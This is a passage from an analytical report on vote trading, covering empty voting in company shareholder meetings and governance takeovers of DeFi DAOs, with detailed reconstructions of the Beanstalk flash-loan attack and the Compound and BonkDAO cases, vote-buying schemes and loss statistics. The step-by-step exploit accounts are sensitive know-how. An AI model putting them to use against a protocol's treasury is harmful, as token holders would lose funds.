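Mason and Perry sought votes for specific disputes, while *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) examined how often investors borrow shares around ordinary record dates. It used a large US custodian bank's share loan records for 6,764 record dates between November 1998 and October 1999. Shares on loan from this bank rose by a quarter, from an average of 0.22% of a company's total on surrounding days to 0.275% on the record date.

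Borrowers paid almost nothing extra for the votes. On the 2,318 record dates with usable fee data, the borrowing fee was 0.0064 percentage points a year higher, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. That would add about $130 to the cost of borrowing the 5% stake in the earlier example. Fees appeared higher during mergers, but the researchers had data for only 166 of those record dates and couldn't rule out a difference of zero.

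Christoffersen and colleagues think lenders give votes away because they don't know how to use them and hope that better-informed investors will. Hu and Black offer a less comforting explanation: a single vote has little value to its owner even when control of the company is worth a lot. They use the Shapley value, a measure of how likely a voter is to decide the outcome. If one investor holds a fraction *x* of *n* votes, with *x* below half, and many small shareholders hold the rest, the large investor's value is *x*/(1 − *x*). Each of the other votes has a value of

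(1 − 2*x*) / (*n*(1 − *x*)²)

With no large investor, each of *n* votes has 1/*n* of the power. Once an investor holds 40% of the votes, they have two thirds of the power, and each remaining vote has 56% of the power it had before. At 50%, the remaining votes have none. Shareholders therefore have a reason to sell their votes early and at a low price, before others sell enough to complete a majority, even if they would all be better off refusing.

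Aggarwal and colleagues argue that share lenders do value their votes. Their data cover 7,415 record dates at large US companies and more than 85% of the share lending market. The shares available for lending fell from 24.09% of a company's market value 30 days before the record date to 22.16% on the day, then returned to normal immediately afterwards. Lenders withdrew more shares when a company had performed poorly or when shareholders were due to vote on a merger or another question of control.

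The borrowing fee rose by about 0.018 percentage points a year, nearly three times the earlier estimate but still tiny. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the fee understates what votes are worth, because so many shares are unborrowed that lenders can withdraw some without affecting the price of borrowing. That is a good reason not to treat the fee as the value of a vote, but the withdrawals don't prove that lenders value their votes highly, since recalling $1 million of shares costs only about $20 a day in lost fees. Even after the withdrawals, more than 22% of the average company's shares remained available, far more than the 5% in the example.

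Investors may pay more for votes when they buy shares outright than when they borrow them. Christoffersen and colleagues found no unusual trading in the ordinary share market around record dates, but *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022) did. Share prices fell and trading surged when new buyers could no longer vote at the coming meeting, especially before controversial votes. The 2022 study covers more than 100,000 distributions of voting rights, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

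### Do votes move to better-informed investors?

The main defence of vote trading is that it gives more influence to investors who have studied the company. Laxey, for example, would have received only 1% of any benefit from breaking up British Land. Without extra votes, a campaign might not have been worth its cost, even if it helped every shareholder. Some economic models also support a market for votes because capable managers could win control without buying most of the company. Hu and Black object that these models assume an open contest with a deadline, but real investors can collect votes quietly at any time.

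Christoffersen and colleagues found some support for the defence. Investors borrowed more shares around record dates when the gap between a share's buying and selling prices was wide, which usually means some traders know much more than others. More borrowing was also associated with support for shareholders' proposals and opposition to management's. In the UK, borrowing was lower when a research service had warned investors about a company's proposals on executive pay, perhaps because investors no longer needed someone else to work out how to vote.

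The study could not observe how borrowers voted, though. Aggarwal and colleagues found that management also received less support when lenders recalled more shares. Controversial proposals may therefore increase borrowing, recalls and opposition. Christoffersen and colleagues tested for such a common cause and got results similar to those of their main analysis, but the test relied on variables that only weakly predicted borrowing.

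Even if most borrowed votes improve decisions, a lender can't tell a well-informed borrower who wants the company to succeed from one who has bet against it. The Henderson fund may well have been better informed than other shareholders, but it apparently used that advantage to profit from their losses. It is hard to tell how often this happens from averages over thousands of mostly routine meetings. By 2008, Hu and Black had collected more than 80 cases of investors or companies separating votes from economic ownership, including attempts and rumours, but nobody knows how many others stayed hidden.

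### Disclosure, record dates and the courts

Older laws against buying votes don't fit these methods well. In 1982 a Delaware court ruled that shareholders could sell their votes if the arrangement was fair. Hu and Black argue that an investor who buys shares and hedges them doesn't need that permission, because nobody has sold a vote. A US Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, restricts borrowing shares to vote them, but a later amendment exempted brokers with many retail customers.

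Hu and Black's main remedy was disclosure. Under the US rules they described in 2008, an investor with more than 5% of a company's votes had to report the stake, but cash-settled swaps did not count towards the threshold. Hu and Black proposed that large investors report both votes and economic ownership, along with shares lent or borrowed, and disclose empty voting above a level such as 0.5% of the company. The UK had introduced disclosure of economic ownership during takeover bids in 2005. Switzerland widened its rules in 2007 after investors used derivatives to build large hidden stakes in several companies, but the new rules did not directly address empty voting. As of early 2008, Hong Kong had not introduced further rules in response to the Henderson case.

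Disclosure lets other shareholders see a conflict of interest, but the conflicted shareholder can still vote. Hu and Black also suggested allowing companies to limit empty voting through their charters, for example by asking large shareholders to attest that they are not empty voters.

Another remedy is to shorten the time between the record date and the meeting, so that investors have less time to sell or hedge their shares before voting. The median gap was 54 days in the US data from Christoffersen and colleagues, while UK rules allowed no more than 48 hours. UK companies also had to announce the proposals before the record date, so lenders could decide whether to recall their shares. In the US, the voting documents usually arrived after the record date. But someone can still borrow shares across a short gap, as Laxey did in the UK.

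*The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022) found that US companies still revealed record dates only after the fact 91% of the time, which made it difficult for shareholders to recall lent shares in time to vote. The New York Stock Exchange sold advance information about the dates to selected investors, who could then plan when to borrow or buy votes, while many ordinary shareholders did not know that a record date was coming.

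Canadian courts considered stopping an empty voter in the Telus case. In September 2012 the British Columbia Supreme Court rejected Mason's request for a shareholder meeting on technical grounds, and added that a court might refuse such requests from empty voters. The Court of Appeal overturned the decision a month later. Mason had met the legal requirements for calling a meeting, so the court had no power to refuse just because the fund had little interest in the company's welfare. Fasken's *BC Court of Appeal Rules “Empty Voting” Must be Dealt With...* (2012) explains that the Court of Appeal accepted that empty voting was a concern, but held that regulators or legislators would have to deal with it.

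## Taking over a protocol with borrowed votes: Beanstalk

Stock lenders demand collateral worth slightly more than the shares, which keeps poor investors from borrowing a large block of votes. On 17 April 2022 an attacker got around this at Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a stablecoin called Bean. They flash-borrowed about $1 billion, used it to acquire more than two thirds of Beanstalk's votes, executed a proposal that gave them everything the protocol's contract held, and repaid the loans, all in one transaction.

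### How Beanstalk gave out votes

Beanstalk was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which token holders vote on proposals and contracts can carry out the result. Users who deposited Beans, or shares in exchange pools that contained Beans, immediately received votes called Stalk in proportion to the deposit's value. Deposits also earned some extra Stalk over time.

Anyone with at least 0.1% of all Stalk could make a proposal. Voting normally lasted seven days, but an emergency function could execute a proposal after 24 hours if it had a two-thirds majority. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes the emergency function as a way to deploy fixes quickly. According to *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, by the security company Veridise, the function calculated the majority from whatever deposits the contract held at that moment, so a deposit made seconds earlier counted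 in full.

The 24 hours started when a proposal was filed, not when a voter made a deposit, so an attacker could file a proposal, wait a day and then borrow the votes.

Beanstalk also created new Stalk for every deposit, with no maximum. If existing deposits are worth *V*, an attacker who deposits *X* has a two-thirds majority when

*X*/(*X* + *V*) > 2/3

which means that *X* must be more than twice *V*. Existing deposits were worth about $183 million, so the attacker needed at least $366 million, and somewhat more because of the extra Stalk on older deposits. Honest users could not protect themselves by holding most of the votes, since a large enough deposit would always outvote them. Someone who borrows company shares can get only the shares that other investors are willing to lend.

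### A day of waiting and a single transaction

The attacker started with their own money. According to PostQuantum's *How a $1B Flash Loan Led to the $182M Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, they exchanged 73 ETH for 212,858 Beans on the morning of 16 April and deposited them nine minutes later, which gave them enough Stalk to make proposals. They filed two. Proposal 18 looked blank, but it pointed to a separate contract that would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. Proposal 19 proposed donating $250,000 to Ukraine.

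The attacker then waited just over 25 hours. At 12:24 UTC on 17 April they sent the transaction that carried out the rest of the attack. Rekt's *Beanstalk* reproduces a list of the amounts from PeckShield, the blockchain security company:

1. The attacker flash-borrowed 350 million Dai, 500 million USDC and 150 million USDT (another dollar stablecoin) from Aave. They borrowed about 32 million Beans and 12 million LUSD, a further dollar stablecoin, from two exchanges.
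2. They put this money into two pools on Curve and received about 854 million pool shares, which Beanstalk accepted as deposits.
3. They deposited the shares, voted for proposal 18 and called the emergency function.
4. The proposal transferred the contract's assets to the attacker, including the shares they had just deposited.
5. They withdrew stablecoins from the Curve pools, repaid the three lenders and exchanged what was left for ETH.

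Only the first stage depended on the attacker's wealth:

| Stage | Own capital | Time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buying and depositing Beans | 73 ETH, about $223,000 | 9 minutes |
| Filing the proposals and waiting | nothing beyond the deposit and gas | about 28 hours after the deposit |
| Borrowing, voting, executing and repaying | gas | one transaction |

The agent with $10,000 could have bought less than a twentieth of the Beans that the attacker deposited, so it could not have made the proposal alone. Beanstalk's 0.1% threshold for proposals kept out attackers with very little money, but someone with about $200,000 could meet it and then take several hundred times as much.

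Beanstalk's founders put the attacker's voting share at 67% in a public meeting on the day of the attack, while PostQuantum gives 70% and Veridise 79%. If each pool share counted as roughly $1, the attacker's deposits made up 82% of the total. The extra Stalk on older deposits would lower that slightly, so Veridise's figure fits best, and 67% is probably the voting threshold. The attacker therefore borrowed far more than they needed, and Aave's fee of 0.09% gave them little reason to borrow less.

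### The loss of $182 million and the gain of $76 million

PeckShield provided the widely reported estimate of $182 million, as Morris notes in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022). The amounts in PeckShield's list lead to almost the same total. Leaving out the attacker's borrowed deposits, Beanstalk's contract lost:

- 36.1 million Beans
- its share of a Uniswap pool, containing 10,883 ETH and 32.5 million Beans
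- shares in the two Curve pools, worth about $81 million.

At $1 per Bean and $3,051 per ETH, this comes to $182.7 million. The attacker ended up with 24,830 ETH, worth about $75.8 million at that price, which CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* rounds to $76 million.

The founders said at the meeting that the two figures differ because the larger one included Beans and the smaller one did not. PeckShield's amounts support this explanation. Veridise instead attributes the difference to loan repayments, exchange fees and slippage, which can't be right. The loan repayments returned money that had never belonged to Beanstalk's users, so they don't explain any of the users' loss, and Aave's fee was only $900,000.

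| Where the $182.7 million went | Value in $ million |
|---|---:|
| ETH kept by the attacker | 75.8 |
| Beans stuck in the attacker's contract | 36.4 |
| Beans left in the Curve pools, and small exchange fees | about 68 |
| Aave's fee, the donation and the cost of buying ETH | about 2.5 |

Nearly half of the Beans in the third row were originally in Beanstalk's own contract. The attacker had put about 32 million borrowed Beans into a Curve pool, left them there, and repaid that loan with Beans taken from Beanstalk's users.

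The attacker had already emptied the pools that exchanged Beans for other assets, and so could not sell the remaining Beans. The development team later destroyed the Beans in the attacker's contract, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022).

Beanstalk Farms put the theft at about $77 million in assets other than Beans. The list gives $77.3 million in stablecoins and ETH after the attacker had repaid the loans. The attacker then donated $250,000 and lost about $1.3 million by exchanging the stablecoins for ETH at a worse price than CertiK's. One of the founders said at the meeting that the loss was "around 80 million or so". Most of the smaller estimates therefore describe the same assets at slightly different points.

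The $182 million is a fair measure of the victims' loss at prices before the attack, but Beanstalk's users could never have withdrawn that much together. Beanstalk DAO's *Disclosures* explains that nobody promised to redeem a Bean for a dollar. A holder could only sell it to someone else, usually through a pool, and the price fell as more people sold. One user might have got close to $1 per Bean, but all the users together could have taken out only the other assets in the pools. The same limit applied to the attacker. The $1 billion of stablecoins the attacker borrowed was about 13 times that limit, and borrowing more would not have raised it.

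Beanstalk offered to let the attacker keep a tenth of the money if they returned the rest. Morris reports the bounty as $1.8 million, which looks like a mistake because a tenth of the victims' loss was $18.2 million and a tenth of the attacker's gain was $7.6 million. The attacker sent the ETH through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from, and nobody had recovered it by October 2022, according to PostQuantum.

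### Missed warnings and a disputed audit

The founders had a day to examine the proposals. They noticed that these were the first filed without the development team's knowledge and found them strange. But they thought both were the same request to send money to Ukraine, filed twice by accident, and saw little reason to worry.

Users had also asked about flash loans and governance in Beanstalk's chat channels, but the founders dismissed their concerns, according to The Verge's *Beanstalk dismissed governance attacks lost 182 million*. At the meeting, the founders said they had believed the system was secure against any such attack.

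Omniscia, the company that had audited Beanstalk's code, blamed a "flash-loan susceptible governance flaw". It said the code in use differed from the code it had checked, as Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports. The founders disputed this, saying the emergency function had existed since launch and Omniscia's audit had covered it. According to them, Omniscia argued that the attacker had used types of deposit that Beanstalk began to accept after the audit.

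Both sides may have a point. The emergency function was dangerous from the beginning because it counted votes that someone had held for only a moment. But the attacker got about 93% of their deposits by putting ordinary stablecoins into a single Curve pool. If Beanstalk had accepted only Beans, the attacker would have needed hundreds of millions of them, and only about 108 million existed. If the Curve pools were among the later additions, adding them made it possible to exploit an existing flaw on this scale with a flash loan.

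Beanstalk acknowledged in its summary of the attack, quoted in The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*, that it had lacked a way of counting votes that could resist flash loans. When it relaunched, it moved voting off the blockchain and gave control of the contract to nine community members, five of whom had to sign any change. Under its later rules, two thirds of Stalk can still approve a proposal after 24 hours, but the signers have to execute it and can refuse if they think someone has captured the vote.

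### Earlier flash-loan voting at MakerDAO

MakerDAO counted flash-borrowed votes before Beanstalk did. In October 2020, the developers of B.Protocol, a lending service, used a flash loan to obtain MakerDAO's governance tokens and vote for their own proposal, which gave the service access to MakerDAO's price data. They returned the tokens in the same transaction and stole nothing.

An attacker could also have used a flash loan to win a vote at MakerDAO, but approved proposals there took effect only after a delay, so the attacker would have had to repay the loan before receiving any money from the proposal. At Beanstalk, the stolen assets arrived in time to help repay the loan.

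### Compound's Proposal 289

A voter who buys tokens and keeps them can get past rules that stop flash loans. In July 2024, a group did this at the lending protocol Compound to pass Proposal 289, which would have moved part of Compound's treasury into a vault run by the group's allies. According to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), 29 wallets had bought large amounts of COMP, Compound's governance token, over the previous four months. The proposal received 682,191 votes in favour, 82% of them in the last 34 minutes of voting.

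Other members had been watching the group but suspected it held only about 325,000 tokens, less than half the real number. By the time they could see the rest, it was too late to gather more votes against. The paper argues that the attack would probably have failed if a late surge of votes had extended the voting period.

Unlike the Beanstalk attacker, these voters had their own money at stake. If the price of COMP had fallen by 10%, they would have lost the value of about 68,000 tokens. That loss would not necessarily deter them, because other holders would bear most of the losses from a bad decision, but having to risk their own money makes this kind of attack far more expensive to prepare. The group later cancelled the proposal after negotiations. Compound's voters gave someone the power to veto proposals, so that a group could no longer win just by hiding its votes until the end.

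### BonkDAO, July 2026

The attacker who emptied BonkDAO's treasury in July 2026 seems to have combined both approaches, buying some votes and borrowing others for several days. BonkDAO is the organisation behind BONK, a memecoin on Solana. On 30 June someone proposed sending 4.43 trillion BONK, worth about $20 million, to a wallet they controlled. The proposal needed votes from just 1% of the token's total supply.

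Another wallet bought $8 million of BONK on 4 and 5 July and borrowed the rest of what it needed through DeFi, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, cited in The Defiant's *BonkDAO attacker moves $19M loot into new BONK 2.0 DAO*. Unlock Blockchain attributes a similar claim about borrowing to Lookonchain. The wallet cast 882 billion votes. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reports that only six other voters took part and that the proposal passed with 99.9% in favour.

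The cost of the votes is uncertain. *Explained*, by the security company Halborn, says the attacker spent about $4.4 million. If 4.43 trillion BONK was worth $20 million, then 882 billion was worth about $4 million, so Halborn's figure fits the number of votes much better than $8 million does. However, the wallet may have acquired more tokens than it used. None of these figures shows how many of the votes were borrowed.

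Borrowing probably wasn't essential. A second *SoK*, a 2024 survey of attacks on DAOs, points out that a takeover is most attractive when the treasury is worth a lot compared with the voting tokens. BonkDAO was vulnerable even though all the BONK in existence was worth about $400 million, 20 times the treasury, because the attacker didn't need a majority of all tokens. With a 1% threshold and little interest from other holders, control cost about $4 million, a fifth of what the treasury held.

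Even an attacker who had bought every vote could have afforded a large fall in the price. Suppose they held *q* tokens, took *T* more, and the price then fell by a fraction *d*. They would still have come out ahead if

(*q* + *T*)(1 − *d*) > *q*

The attacker had bought 882 billion tokens and taken 4.43 trillion, so the price could have fallen by 83% before they lost money, assuming they could sell everything at the new price. Borrowing some of the votes reduced this risk further. About an hour after the theft, the attacker began to sell $5.3 million of the bought and borrowed BONK from the voting wallet, according to Chainalysis. Like the hedge fund in the Henderson case, the attacker stood to gain if the price fell after they sold any borrowed tokens.

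The attacker's proposal was public for six days, and its listed actions included the transfer of 4.43 trillion BONK. But Rekt's *BonkDAO* notes that there was no delay between approval and execution, so nobody could react once the result was final.

The attacker had more trouble turning the tokens into money. They sent $188,000 to an exchange and moved about $19 million to a wallet that requires several signatures, where Chainalysis said it remained. South Korea's Upbit suspended BONK deposits and withdrawals, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). The attacker's profit depends on how much of the BONK they can sell.

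Some observers questioned whether this was an attack at all. Protos quotes Ogle, an adviser to another crypto project, who asked, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?" The rules did allow the transfer, and anyone could read the proposal. *SoK* offers a more useful distinction. When the holders of another organisation, DigixDAO, voted to dissolve it, they shared its ETH among all token holders in proportion to their holdings. Whether or not a court would call it fraud, BonkDAO's voter took from the minority by sending the treasury to a wallet chosen by the proposer and leaving the other holders with nothing.

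### Other governance attacks in 2026

Borrowed votes don't appear to have been important in other recent cases. In August 2026 an attacker spent about $951 on governance tokens of Term Labs, a lending project, and used them to take about $8.5 million from its vaults, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026). That article briefly summarizes another outlet's report, so its figures need some caution. If they are right, the agent with $10,000 could have paid for the votes ten times over without borrowing.

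The same month, the exchange Binance helped stop a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, reports that the DAO had set a low threshold for submitting proposals.

In October an attacker won control of Hifi Finance, another lending project, through a last-minute vote and moved about $1 million of collateral. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports that the blockchain researcher Spreek linked the vote to four transfers that came through Tornado Cash. The transfers suggest that the attacker brought money from elsewhere, but they don't show whether the attacker used it to buy votes or as collateral to borrow them.

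Tornado Cash's DAO also faced a suspicious proposal in 2026. Security researchers warned that it would replace important addresses with lookalikes controlled by the attacker, according to Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn*. In 2023, an attacker had got voters in the same DAO to approve a disguised proposal and used it to give themselves a majority of the votes, so they no longer needed to buy or borrow any.

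Flash loans have not become the usual way to capture a vote, even though they need the least capital. Many protocols no longer count votes held for only an instant. When few people vote and few tokens trade, control can also be so cheap that an attacker has little need for a loan.

### Buying votes without buying tokens

An attacker can also pay token holders to vote a certain way. The holders keep their tokens and bear any loss in value, so the attacker gets the votes without exposure to the token's price. Some protocols have open vote markets, mostly for decisions about which exchange pools should receive reward tokens.

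In elections with a secret ballot, a vote buyer can't check how the seller voted. Votes on a blockchain are usually public, so a contract can hold the buyer's money, check how each address voted and pay only those that voted as agreed, without either side having to trust the other.

The price may be very low, for much the same reason that Hu and Black gave for company shares. Suppose 10,000 people hold equal shares of a DAO with a $20 million treasury. If a proposal to take the treasury passes, each loses $2,000. But a holder who thinks their own vote has only a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result expects to lose just $2 by selling it. The agent could offer just under $2 to each of 5,001 holders with its $10,000. With about $500 more, it could offer each of them $2.10, paying $10,502 for control of $20 million.

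Real holders might demand more. Once a buyer is close to a majority, each remaining vote is more likely to be decisive, and a public offer warns everyone to vote against the proposal. Large holders, who often have most of the votes, also have much more to lose than $2,000. The example works best for a DAO whose tokens are spread among many small holders who don't coordinate.

A "Dark DAO", a vote-buying group that conceals its members and how many votes it controls, would remove the public warning. In one design, holders place the keys that control their votes inside secure hardware, which runs a program that nobody can secretly change. The program casts the votes and pays the holders, who can't take the money and then vote differently. Outsiders see ordinary addresses voting and can't tell which ones belong to the group.

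Compound's members misjudged the size of a group that had simply spread its tokens over 29 wallets. With a Dark DAO, even a careful search of the blockchain might not reveal how close a buyer was to a majority. Requiring voters to hold their tokens for weeks would not help much either, because the sellers may have held theirs for years.

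## Attackers' own capital against the value taken

In the vote-buying example, about $10,500 was enough to control a $20 million treasury, while Eisenberg used more than $10 million to take about $105 million from Mango's users. Several datasets now cover enough attacks to estimate how often attackers used borrowed money, but they contain much less information about how much of their own money attackers used.

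### How much flash loan attacks have taken

Remo Stieger and Tim Hall scanned 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains for *Flash in the Pan*, a study in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. They found 72 flash loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*. That was 18.44% of the $6.568 billion lost in all 254 successful DeFi attacks that Stieger and Hall identified in that period.

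Flash loan attacks made up 28% of the attacks but a smaller share of the losses. Despite the attackers' access to enormous loans, these attacks cost $16.8 million each on average, compared with $29.4 million for the other 182. The comparison mixes very different targets, however. *SoK*, the 2022 survey of DeFi attacks, records ten incidents at bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, that cost $860 million in total.

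A few large attacks caused most of the losses. Losses ranged from $80,000 to $197 million per attack, and attacks of $10 million or more caused over 88% of the total. One governance attack, evidently the one on Beanstalk, cost $181 million, or 15% of the total.

Stieger and Hall divided the attacks into those that manipulated a price feed and those that exploited faulty protocol logic. Faulty logic accounted for 28% of flash loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that. The Beanstalk loss presumably counts as faulty logic in the second period, because its attacker did not manipulate a price feed. Logic losses in that period were at most 55% of $1.211 billion, or $666 million, so Beanstalk made up at least 27% of them. Because one attack had such a large effect on the result, the typical attack may have changed less than the percentages suggest.

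A real shift towards faulty logic would affect how much capital attackers need. Manipulating a price takes more money when the pool is deeper, whereas an attacker exploiting faulty logic may need only enough to bring the protocol into a state where the fault can be exploited for profit, which is sometimes almost nothing. Attacks on faulty logic aren't necessarily smaller. *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) lists 20 that caused $405.71 million in total losses, an average of about $20 million.

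Stieger and Hall call flash loan attacks significant "but not existential". In all but one of the six-month periods they examined, victims lost at most 0.5% of the amount borrowed through flash loans. That share is small partly because the total borrowed counts the same money each time a pool lends it. But victims lost roughly 13 times the $90 million that lenders had earned by January 2025 in Mandin's data, although the two studies cover slightly different periods and blockchains.

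### The Bank of England blog's $6.5 billion

Saggers and colleagues gave a much larger figure in a 2023 post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. They wrote that attackers had stolen over $6.5 billion in attacks "directly attributable to flash loans". Earlier in the post, they gave at least $6.5 billion as the total stolen from DeFi.

The larger claim is almost certainly a mistake. The post counts 45 flash loan attacks among roughly 150 attacks in DefiLlama's list. If those 45 had cost $6.5 billion, the average would have been $144 million, more than the loss at Cream Finance. Stieger and Hall's data cover more than an additional year, yet they found only $1.211 billion in flash loan losses. Their total for all DeFi attacks, $6.568 billion, is close to the post's figure. DLT Science's *Flash Loan Attacks in Decentralised Finance*, an undated overview, puts flash loan losses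 at over $750 million, which also fits the smaller total.

### Which attacks count as flash loan attacks

Even careful counts of flash loan losses depend on how researchers classify each attack. On 28 October 2026, the security company SlowMist listed a loss of $1.013 million from a lending pool on the Avalanche blockchain as a "Smart Contract Vulnerability". Its entry describes a fault that let the attacker draw the same money twice and does not mention a flash loan. EconoTimes' *Avalanche Tranche Vault Loses About $1.01 Million in USD Coin (USDC)* (2026) appears to describe the same event, but cites another security company, Blockaid, as saying that a flash loan enabled it. The classification therefore determines whether the entire loss is counted as a flash loan loss.

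A flash loan may also be one step in a longer attack. In November 2026, someone withdrew about $308,000 from the lending protocol MORE in roughly ten transactions. Blockaid linked the withdrawals to a position that was liquidated after a flash loan, according to EconoTimes' *MORE’s Wrapped Flow (WFLOW) Reserve Loses About $308,000 in Exploit* (2026).

Huang, Qiu and colleagues count 135 reported flash loan attacks by November 2025 in *FlashShield*, nearly twice Stieger and Hall's total. Their count runs 16 months later, which explains part of the difference, and looser classification may explain some of the rest. Those months include the May 2025 attack on the exchange Cetus. Zealynx's *Flash loan attacks* puts the loss at $223 million, more than in any single attack in Stieger and Hall's data.

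### Seven attacks compared

The table below compares the attacks from earlier sections with the June 2022 attack on Inverse Finance, a lending protocol. Amounts are in millions of dollars unless marked otherwise.

| Attack | Flash loans | Own capital | Victim loss | Net take | Loss per $100 borrowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| bZx, 15 February 2020 | 2.65 | $132 in fees | 0.62 | 0.32 | $23.30 |
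| bZx, 18 February 2020 | 2.12 | $119 in fees | 0.76 | 0.67 | $36.00 |
| Cream, October 2021 | 2,100 | unknown | 130 | unknown | $6.20 |
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | 1,044 | 0.22 | 182.7 | 75.8 | $17.50 |
| Inverse, June 2022 | 609 | unknown | 5.8 | unknown | $1.00 |
| Mango, October 2022 | none | 10–13 | about 105 | 36–39 | – |
| Makina, January 2026 | 280 | gas fees | 5.1 | nothing | $1.80 |

The bZx figures use the ETH prices from Qin and colleagues. Saggers and colleagues give the loans and losses for Cream and Inverse, but not the attackers' own capital or net take. Their figures cover only loans from Aave, so either attacker may have borrowed more elsewhere. Mango's loss includes the $67 million that Eisenberg later returned, but his net take excludes it. His loan from Mango was the money he took, not funding for the attack. The Makina entry covers the original attacker, not the builder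 and validator who kept about $0.7 million.

Loan size is a poor predictor of loss size in this table, although larger flash loans broadly go with larger losses. This is partly because the two smallest loans date from early 2020, when DeFi held much less money. Victims lost $36 for every $100 borrowed in the second bZx attack and about $1 at Inverse. Applying the ratio from the first bZx attack to Inverse would have predicted a loss of $142 million, 24 times the real one. The Cream attacker borrowed about twice as much as the Beanstalk attacker but caused a smaller loss.

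A large loan may not lead to any loss. Saggers and colleagues did not link one of the five largest Aave loans in their data, for $396 million in May 2021, to an attack. The other four funded three attacks, because two of the loans went to the Beanstalk attacker.

The amount of money an attacker can reach explains individual losses better. Makina's pool lost nearly everything it held, and Eisenberg took all that Mango had available to lend. *SoK* used a statistical model to compare many incidents and found that losses rose with the value held in the victims' contracts. That value wasn't the only factor. Decentralised exchanges held 41% of the value in the survey and suffered 12% of the losses, while bridges and protocols that invest users' deposits held 30% and suffered 44%. The model did not include loan size or the attacker's wealth, so it can't show whether either affected losses.

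### Returns on attackers' own money

The return on an attacker's own capital varies even more than the loss per dollar borrowed. Eisenberg made three to four times what he put in, the Beanstalk attacker made about 340 times, and the second bZx attacker made over 5,000 times. These ratios depend on what counts as capital. 11:FS's *What the bZx flash loan exploit says about the future of DeFi* puts the cost of the first bZx loan at no more than $8.71, while Qin and colleagues count $132.36 in fees, probably because they include the later repayments. Using the smaller figure makes the return on the same attack 15 times as high.

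Attackers earned some of the highest returns without a flash loan. In 2026 the lending protocol Ploutos Money mistakenly used the price of bitcoin as the price of the stablecoin USDC. An attacker deposited eight USDC and borrowed 187 ETH, according to Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks*. The protocol lost almost $400,000, nearly 50,000 times the deposit. The attacker acted one block after the faulty setting took effect, so some observers suspected an insider. Bonzo's attacker also posted only a few dollars of collateral and had an even higher return.

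A well-funded attacker can also lose money. Protos' *Venus Protocol hacker lost $4.7M after nine months of planning* describes someone who spent nine months accumulating THE, the token of the exchange Thena. The attacker bypassed the lending platform Venus's cap on THE collateral, raised the token's price, and borrowed almost $15 million against it. Liquidators then sold the collateral into a thin market. The security company BlockSec calculated that the attacker put in $9.92 million and kept about $5.2 million, a loss of 47%.

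Venus was left with $2.1 million of bad debt, so both sides lost money on the blockchain. The attacker may have profited elsewhere, for instance by betting on the price of THE at a conventional exchange. Early reports described the event simply as a $3.7 million hack, a figure that readers could mistake for the attacker's profit.

### What the datasets leave out

Attackers need some money to start, at least enough to pay for gas. *SoK* traced this money by finding the first transaction that funded each attacker's address, then repeating the search from the sender's address. Of 261 attackers, 49% got their first funds from a centralised exchange and 36% from Tornado Cash, directly or through other addresses. The rest used other sources, such as mining pools and bridges, or could not be traced.

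The survey records the source of attackers' funds but not the amount. It defines a profit-seeking attacker's goal as an increase in the market value of their holdings, but its incident data measure only victims' losses. The attacker's gain can differ from the victims' loss because attackers leave money behind. In 6 of at least 18 attacks that sent transactions through a private channel, arbitrage bots appear to have competed for profit left by a badly planned attack.

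The missing amounts should not be hard to add, since the transactions that *SoK* traced include them. But the first deposit is only a rough measure of an attacker's own capital, because the attacker may leave part of it unspent or bring in more money through another address.

SlowMist's database is much larger, with 2,328 incidents and about $39.1 billion in losses by late October 2026. Its recent entries list the target, loss and attack method, but not the attacker's capital or profit. Someone setting a bond could use such records to estimate the harm an attack might do, but not what the attacker could gain or had to risk.

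### Drift and KelpDAO

The two largest DeFi thefts reported by early September 2026 were each bigger than any flash loan attack in the table. Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026) reports losses of $285 million at Drift Protocol, a futures exchange, and $290 million at KelpDAO, a protocol for earning rewards on ETH. Together they account for about 44% of the year's losses to that point. Whale Alert reports that both thefts have been linked to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

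Whale Alert does not explain how either theft worked, so its figures don't show whether borrowed capital played a part. The common causes it lists for 2026 suggest that capital mattered less than access: stolen keys, deception of staff or users, failures in bridges' checks, governance attacks and faulty hardware wallets. Someone with a protocol's keys can simply transfer its money. A bridge that accepts a false message may release tokens to the sender without requiring a deposit.

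BTC-ECHO's *XRP-Paukenschlag*, a German article from 2026, claims instead that the largest DeFi exploits of the previous two months all used flash loans. It is weak evidence about Drift or KelpDAO because it doesn't name the exploits and is about a blockchain on which flash loans are impossible.

A thief may also borrow through DeFi after the theft, using stolen tokens as collateral for something easier to sell. Such a loan increases what the thief can keep but isn't needed to take the money. DeFi can also help thieves hide assets stolen elsewhere. According to Law360's *DeFi Accountability Issues Exposed By Binance Hack*, lawyers said the $6.4 billion hack of Binance, a centralised exchange, showed how DeFi can help attackers move assets beyond the reach of freezing powers.

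### Do flash loans cause losses?

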